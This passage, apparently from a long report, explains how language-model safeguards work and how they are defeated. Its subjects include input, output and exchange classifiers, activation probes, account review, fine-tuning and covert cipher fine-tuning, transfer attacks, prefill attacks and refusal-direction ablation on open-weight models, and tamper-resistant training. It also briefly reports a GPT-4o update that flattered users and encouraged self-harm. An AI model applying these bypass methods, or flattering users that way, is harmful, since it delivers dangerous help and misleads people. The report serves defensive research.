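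If a request gets past the input classifier, the main model may still refuse it, and its ability to do so can improve a lot between versions. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra (announced in September 2026) refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the gain to new training techniques. It also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, so the gain doesn't seem to come from over-refusal.

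The provider can monitor a model's reasoning while the model works. Anthropic never returns Fable 5's raw reasoning to customers, so the provider can see text that an attacker can't. Timm and colleagues recommend screening this reasoning because a plan to comply may appear there in plain words even when the final answer is in code or another language. They base this advice on public descriptions of defences and their own red-teaming, and don't measure how much such a monitor would catch.

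Providers can also monitor the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. OpenAI added activation classifiers against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. For Anthropic's version, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the full method. Their probe is a simple formula that turns the activations $\psi_t$ at token $t$ into a score,

$$z_t = a^\top \psi_t + b$$

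where training sets the numbers $a$ and $b$. A high score means that the exchange looks harmful. To prevent one odd token from triggering the filter, the researchers average the score over 16 consecutive tokens during training, which gives $\bar z_t$.

Training the probe is harder than the formula suggests because each label covers a whole exchange. Two answers may share a harmless first paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, and push the probe towards a useless score of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's share of the loss by

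$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. Tokens that look harmless to the probe count for almost nothing, so it can treat the first paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. They reuse activations the model has already computed to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

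The last automatic check is on the answer. Anthropic's red-teamers got past output classifiers that read only the answer by having the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the text looked harmless without the prompt. Others got past input filters by scattering a request in fragments through a long, harmless document. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

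Disguises of this kind can make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without a disguise, 49% under one and 32.3% under another. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop in accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so defenders shouldn't rely on it.

### What red-teaming of the filters found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by paying people to attack them. Participants looked for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language-model judge counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

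| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by red-teamers | Computing cost relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

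In the last design, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing this design without finding a strategy that worked on all eight questions.

The cost saving is the firmest result. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. If the first and last designs were equally strong, and every query had the same small probability of exposing a vulnerability, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the bounty partway through. A bounty programme can also miss universal jailbreaks. Nobody in the programme found one for the third design, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

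Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The gain appears smaller in the table, where their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The 0.05% also includes requests that deserved a refusal, so the rate of false refusals is somewhat lower.

Such low figures are possible because these classifiers cover a narrow subject. A classifier that covers a wider one catches more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. By August the company had rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, and the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists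 can't use it for much of their work.

Cybersecurity filters also block legitimate requests. Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as writing exploits, low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. Its classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, but they also block much of the third as a deliberate safety margin and sometimes block benign work. OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity too (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). An ASR for a filtered service therefore means little without the service's false-refusal rate, because a provider can lower the ASR by accepting more false refusals.

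### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Providers call the use of several imperfect layers defence in depth. Suppose that a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a service, and the model by itself would comply with 20% of them. Each of two filters misses 10%, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past the model and both filters. If the layers fail independently, the ASR is

$$0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.002 = 0.2\%$$

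Of the 1,000 attacks, 200 get past the model, 20 of those get past the first filter, and two get past the second.

Real filters tend to miss the same attacks. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably both fail on a disguise that the examples didn't include. If the second filter misses half of the 20 attacks that the first one missed, ten succeed and the ASR is 1%. If it misses all 20, the ASR is 2%, and the second filter has added nothing. For filters with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses,

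$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With both miss rates at 10%, this equals $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises the ASR from 0.2% to 0.74%.

The filters' failures can also coincide with the model's. An unusual encoding, for example, might get past both a filter and the model's refusal training. If each filter misses 10% of 1,000 attacks, then in the worst case both miss the same 100 and the model complies with every one. The ASR is then 10%, fifty times the simple estimate.

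A provider gains most by adding a filter that makes different mistakes from its existing ones. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming. The scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and the mixed pair let fewer attacks through. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of filter, but it probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the best mix using the same exchanges on which they tested it, and the people who wrote the attacks weren't trying to defeat the probe.

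The multiplication above applies only if either filter can block an attack on its own. In Anthropic's lower-compute design, the larger classifier receives only what the probe passes on, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches it. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, the pair would miss 19%. Anthropic limits these misses by setting the probe to pass on far more traffic than the system finally blocks.

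An attacker who understands the layers can work on them one at a time. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a model with an input filter and an output filter that together reduced the ASR of existing attacks to 0% on a set of severe requests. They then developed a separate way to defeat each layer and combined them, which raised the ASR to 71%. Knowing which layer stopped an attempt helps such an attacker. When Anthropic's API blocks a request, it returns a category that is useful to honest developers, but an attacker can also learn from it that a classifier stopped the request.

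### Account review

An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed when the ASR is only 0.2%. If they try 1,000 different attacks, each with an independent 0.2% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is about 86%. They will also fail many hundreds of times, and a provider that keeps records can notice those failures.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the search needs is whether the classifier flagged each query. Any single query is hard to recognise as an attack, but the search triggers many flags. The researchers recommend monitoring across interactions as well as within each one.

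Closed providers can retain traffic and analyze it later. Anthropic retains Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and customers who want their traffic deleted at once generally can't use the model. OpenAI runs offline detection and has worked on safeguards that take account of a user's other conversations. A provider can ban accounts it judges abusive, which may include a researcher's.

A provider can also treat accounts differently without banning anyone. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, while Anthropic gives verified life scientists more permissive biology safeguards. A red-teamer whose early attempts trigger a flag may face a stricter model for the rest of the experiment, so two teams that send identical prompts could record different ASRs.

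### Patching a hosted model

When someone reports a jailbreak, a closed provider can change the service for everyone at once. Fable 5 needed such a patch within days of its launch on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

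According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had been minor because every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but comparison with weaker models is the right test of how much an attacker gained.

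The company has since drafted a scale for such judgements with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other criteria.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, and attackers vary their techniques. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they wrote new ones based on the same ideas. A tester who copies old prompts may mostly measure how well the provider keeps up with published attacks. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which keeps old vulnerabilities closed but does little to detect new ones.

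Because of the patch, Fable 5 had different filters on 10 June and 2 July, so an ASR reported for a hosted model needs to include the test date. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but AISI points out that the developer can't withdraw or update the copies people already have.

### Fine-tuning endpoints

Some providers let customers upload examples and train a private version of a closed model, which changes the weights without revealing them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 to train on, were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. The same year, Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that training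 on 340 examples removed the model's protections with a 95% success rate.

Providers responded by screening the uploaded data and testing the finished model. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei et al., 2024) got around both checks by first teaching GPT-4 a code and then training it on harmful material written in that code. Each training example looked harmless, and the model acted on 99% of harmful instructions written in the code. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen et al., 2025) later fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to comply in detail with severely harmful requests.

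Fine-tuning attacks the safeguard in the model itself, but the provider can keep its filters running. In the earlier example, a fine-tuned model that complied with everything would raise the ASR from 0.2% to 1% if the two filters still failed independently. Independence is an optimistic assumption when the attacker has taught the model a code the filters can't read. Fine-tuning may also shift the activations a probe relies on. A provider can avoid the problem by not offering fine-tuning on its most capable models, so a tester should check whether the fine-tuning endpoint accepts the target model before treating these results as relevant.

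### Transfer from open-weight models

The best-known demonstration of transfer attacks on closed models is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). They used the internal computations of small open-weight models to search for strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made the models more likely to comply. The strings also worked on closed models, succeeding on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% of those to Claude 2.

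Transfer is possible because models learn from similar data and develop similar weaknesses. Some of the open-weight models in the 2023 experiment had also been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason their attacks worked on OpenAI's models. If they were right, Anthropic's measures against distillation may also help protect Claude from transferred attacks, because they make it harder to build a close imitation of Claude to practise on.

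*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) later tested strings of this kind on 13 open-weight models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently. Transfer to a modern closed service is harder still, because the attack must also get past filters that the attacker has never seen. In the *STACK* experiment, an attack developed without any access to the target system succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 71% when the researchers could query the target. They had built the target themselves, so the result shows that transfer against layered filters is feasible but does not give a success rate for any commercial service.

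The newest comparison of closed models is FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026, which used the same set of attacks on every model and tuned them to none. The attacks produced universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 but not for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They were fixed prompts and involved no search on a substitute model, so the results are only indirect evidence about transfer from open-weight models. The results do suggest that the success of a ready-made attack depends largely on the target's own defences, as the gap between PaLM 2 and Claude 2 had already suggested in 2023.

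## What an attacker can change when the weights are public

A provider can withdraw an API field, screen an answer or ban an account only while requests pass through its own servers. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it elsewhere and has four further options. In rough order of increasing skill and cost, these are leaving out the host's filters, writing the start of the model's answer, altering its internal activations and retraining it. In published tests, the cheaper methods are usually enough to defeat a model's refusals. Retraining matters most when the attacker wants the model to have a skill it lacks.

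### Leaving out the filters

An attacker needs no skill to leave out the filters, and the only real cost is the hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fits on an ordinary computer, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them takes about 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals own such a machine, but many could rent one for a few hours.

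A local copy also has no account review, so an attacker can repeat a refused request indefinitely without anyone noticing. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested repetition alone. They sent each of 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 115 times. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently, so repetition doesn't defeat every open-weight model.

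### Writing the start of the answer

Prefilling requires a little programming. No provider can disable it on a local copy, so an attacker can always write the opening words of the answer, on which shallow refusals depend. In their main experiment, Struppek and colleagues tested 23 strategies for writing these openings on 50 models from six developers. For most strategies, another public model, whose refusals had already been removed, wrote five variants of the opening for each request. Each request therefore got 115 prefilled attempts, as many as in the plain test. Two judge models scored the answers, and an attempt counted as a success only if both rated the answer as giving substantial help.

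The researchers report two success rates. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if any of the five variants of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For a set of requests $\mathcal{R}$,

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} S(r,a), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_a S(r,a)$$

$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}}$ is the success rate of an attacker who uses the single most successful strategy on every request, and $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is the success rate of one who tries every strategy on every request. If one strategy works only on the first two of four requests and another works only on the last two, $\text{ASR}_{\text{best}}$ is 50% and $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is 100%.

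All the major open-weight families proved vulnerable. Among six large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and more than 90% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. With all strategies available, the rate approached 100% for nearly every model, with the main exception being the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, at 75%. Simple openings succeeded less often. A generic promise to help worked on an average of 19.6% of requests and a promise that named the topic on 47.1%, compared with 73.7% for the most effective strategy, which imitates an internal system message.

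Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of that thinking. Several models then wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, which is right for a local copy because whoever runs the model can read its reasoning. On a closed service that hides the reasoning, the same output would be a failed attack.

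OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was trained to refuse through deliberative alignment, resisted prefills in its reasoning fairly well, with an $\text{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ of 25%. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning, the rate rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. Almost all the strategies lowered its score on a standard mathematics test, normally 96.2%, by between 10 and 54 percentage points. The researchers then wrote a prefill specifically for gpt-oss that imitated the model's own safety analysis but concluded that the request was allowed. It succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by less than five points. Deliberative alignment gives some protection against crude interference, but only if the reasoning takes place and the attacker hasn't written its conclusion.

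These rates show that refusals fail, but they are weaker evidence of how much the answers would help someone build a weapon. Most requests asked for general information, all the judges were language models, and the researchers didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct.

### Two recent tests by FAR.AI

In November 2026, FAR.AI reported a prefill that an attacker doesn't have to adapt to the request. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they began its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every threat domain they tested.

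A fixed text matters because thousands of people can copy what one person wrote. Given the 0.3%, a tester who sent only direct requests would have rated K3.1 Pro among the safest models available, and would have been right about how it treats an ordinary user.

FAR.AI's May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that not every high score is due to prefilling or public weights. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) ran all the attacks in *Security Stress Test* through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three attacks succeeded at rates of 98% to 100% in each domain. The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

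| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Access needed | Attacker's time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak published for the previous model, V3.2 | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | User's message and system message | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled safety assessment | User's message, system message and prefill | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The quickest attack was a jailbreak shared on social media for V3.2, which worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Prefilling took ten times as long and was no more effective. Removing the prefill field from DeepSeek's API would not have stopped the other two attacks, but a tester who had tried only prefilling might have concluded that DeepSeek should remove it.

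None of the three attacks needed the weights, so the test doesn't measure what an attacker gains from public weights. Public weights matter once a jailbreak is known, because DeepSeek can block it on its own API but not on downloaded copies.

### Altering internal activations

An attacker who knows something about neural networks can leave the text alone and change the numbers that the network computes while processing it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended largely on one direction in the space of activations. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to length one, this difference is the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. Removing it from an activation vector $h$ gives

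$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose a toy network has two activations, $h = (3, 4)$, and its refusal direction is $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$. Removing the component of $h$ along $\hat{r}$ gives $h' = (0, 4)$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing after this kind of change. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

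An attacker can also make the change permanent by writing it into the weights, which hobbyists call abliteration. Many hobbyists share the altered models online, so anyone can download one without having the skill to make it. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published in West Point's journal CTC Sentinel, tested such models for terrorist misuse.

Struppek and colleagues compared abliterated models with prefilled ones. With five attempts per request, the abliterated gpt-oss-120b gave harmful help on 98.3% of requests, and the two versions of Qwen3-Next on 91.6% and 78.2%. These rates are roughly the same as those for all the prefill strategies combined. The answers differed more in quality. When GPT-5.2 compared pairs of answers for clarity, completeness and depth, it preferred the prefilled gpt-oss in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next, it preferred the abliterated model in 85.8% of cases for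 the non-reasoning version and 92.2% for the reasoning one. The comparison was preliminary and used a single judge, but it suggests that an attacker can't assume the more technical method gives better answers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the earlier idea of a single direction by describing 11 kinds of refusal, each with its own direction. Refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to refusals where the model lacked an ability or the user had left out information. When the researchers removed directions, other components of refusal remained. This may partly explain why the abliterated reasoning version of Qwen3-Next still withheld help on a fifth of requests.

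### Retraining the weights

Retraining requires a set of examples, some computing time and some trial and error. An attacker with a local copy can do it without anyone screening the training data or testing the finished model, unlike on a closed provider's fine-tuning endpoint.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, is the broadest comparison of such attacks. The researchers tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the attacks retrained the weights, two of them on harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and the ninth altered activations. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack, as a patient attacker might. They kept the most harmful result from the trials in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell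 by no more than 10%.

The limit on lost ability matters because careless retraining can ruin a model. When the researchers ignored the limit and retrained all the weights of Qwen3-8B, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to every harmful request and still be of little use.

TamperBench scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an ASR of 80%. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that damaged it most. The most effective attack, which combines harmful training examples with a jailbreak technique, averaged 0.84. That is only slightly higher than the 0.82 for plain retraining on harmful examples and the 0.81 for a version that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

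A few larger models were no more resistant. Retraining the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 64 harmful examples, using the method that needs less compute, brought it to 0.93.

### Malicious fine-tuning as a test before release

If attackers will be able to remove a model's refusals, its developer needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss by carrying out the attack itself before others could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, malicious fine-tuning, which aims to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field as well as compliant.

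For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the trained models with closed and open-weight models on risk evaluations.

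The important comparison among the closed models was with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the "High" level of its risk framework in both fields. The maliciously trained gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI also compared it with open-weight models to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. It found that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capability available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance it. Both results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

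This test is a better basis for a release decision than a jailbreak score. A low ASR on gpt-oss would have offered little reassurance, because attackers can remove the safeguard it measures. The test was also demanding, because OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers.

It still can't establish the true worst case, because attackers may later apply better training methods and tools to the same weights. The comparison with other open-weight models also has a weakness, because the baseline rises with every release. If ten successive models each raise the available capability by 5%, the total increase is 63%, although none of the ten would have looked like a substantial advance when it came out.

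### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Casper and colleagues observe that an attacker with enough data and training can undo any safeguard in the weights, so developers can only hope to make removing it burdensome enough.

One approach is to simulate the attack during training. In outline, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{useful}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big]$$

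where $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$. The first term keeps the model useful, the second penalises harmful behaviour that appears after the attack, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The weakness is that a real attacker may train for longer than the simulated one, or in a different way.

Hossain and colleagues' test included five models whose developers had added defences of this general type. The best-known defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the model with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, reduced the average damage from harmless retraining from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious retraining, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

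The team then applied seven defences to three models and attacked the defended models. None of the defences withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Some worked against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful. In the best case, a defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the same attack at full strength, every configuration of the two defences in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

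According to Hossain and colleagues, papers that introduce defences frequently report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas other teams' tests have found resistance to several hundred at best. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain concludes that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe once someone modifies it. TamperBench supports that conclusion for refusals, but it did not test defences that aim to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

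### Removing dangerous training data

An attacker cannot extract knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their filter first searched each document for technical terms on a list. A document with two or more of the terms went to a small classifier, which judged whether the content was dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

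The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens of the missing material for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Retraining on harmless text quickly undid those other defences but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

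This is the most encouraging result on tamper resistance, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and a well-funded attacker could run it for much longer.

A more immediate weakness is that a model can use information it has never learned if the attacker puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when they received the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, which diverts harmful internal activity, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find such material by searching could simply read it. That is a fair reply when the model only looks up a fact, but it is less reassuring if the attacker needs help applying what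 the document contains.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. They also cite OpenAI's finding that one implementation was ineffective on gpt-oss. Cybersecurity is a particularly difficult case because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge.

### Moonshot's attempt with exploit skills

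Moonshot tried a form of data removal for cybersecurity in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 400 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model improved steadily at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as post-training continued. It traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

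Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to gain the ability to run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives the company's figures for two other models.

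| Model | Exploit tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the safeguard, which few developers do. The comparison shows that the safeguard had a small effect. Without the removals, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the skill apparently came with general coding ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

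These figures describe the model as Moonshot released it and do not show how quickly an attacker could restore the lost skill by retraining on security data. There is reason to expect this to be easy, because K3.1 Pro probably retains whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3 and removed material only from later stages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of pretraining.

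The test also covers only one kind of attack. Government evaluators have looked at longer operations, in which a model has to work its way through a simulated company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that by December, K3.1 Pro was performing about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Anyone can now download a model similar in ability to Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners.

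Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, so its weights don't extend what attackers can already do. AISI's result is compatible with that claim about timing. But attackers who use the closed models have to get past filters and account reviews, so comparing capabilities doesn't fully measure what the release adds.

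### Releases that nobody can recall

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after people outside the company found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which Casper and colleagues report had more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, which makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

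For this reason, it is much better to find flaws before a release than after it. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer first offers partial access and watches for problems. Moonshot did this briefly with K3.1 Pro. It opened the API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave outsiders at most 12 days to look for flaws before the weights were due. FAR.AI published its prefill result on 9 November, five days after the promised date.

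Supporters of open release argue first that it helps research. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Much of the evidence in this section also exists only because researchers had access to the weights. Outside researchers could not have found the refusal direction in a closed model or run TamperBench on it. Sirisha Rambhatla, who directs the Waterloo laboratory behind TamperBench, considers open-weight models essential to research and accountability, and says the weaknesses her team found may not be unique to open-weight models.

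This is a strong case for having open-weight models, but a weaker one for releasing the most capable ones. *Deep Ignorance* produced its results with models that were not meant to compete with the best of their size. Some questions require a model near the frontier, and for those a developer could give selected researchers access to the weights before deciding on a public release.

The other argument is that open models help defenders, who want the most capable models. Moonshot mentions teams that check old software that rarely gets a security review. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions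 more. Closed services are an imperfect substitute because their cybersecurity filters block some legitimate work. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

The disagreement depends on how quickly defenders can act, and a few examples can't settle that. The answer probably also differs between fields. A model that can exploit a software flaw loses that advantage once people fix the flaw, so the harm from an irreversible release can shrink with time. No comparable fix protects the human body from a new pathogen, so permanent release is a greater concern in biology. Biology is also the field where filtering the pretraining data has so far worked best.

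AISI's December results suggest that open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind closed ones on offensive cybersecurity tasks, as they were in July. Organisations with access to the best closed models therefore have about that long to find and fix their own flaws before attackers can use similar abilities without any filter.

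## Licences, terms of service and permission to test

Legal terms affect which models a university or safety company tests and how, because it usually can't ignore them as a criminal misusing a model can. Users accept a licence for the file when they download an open-weight model, whereas using a closed model requires a contract for an account, which the provider can suspend.

### Open-weight licences

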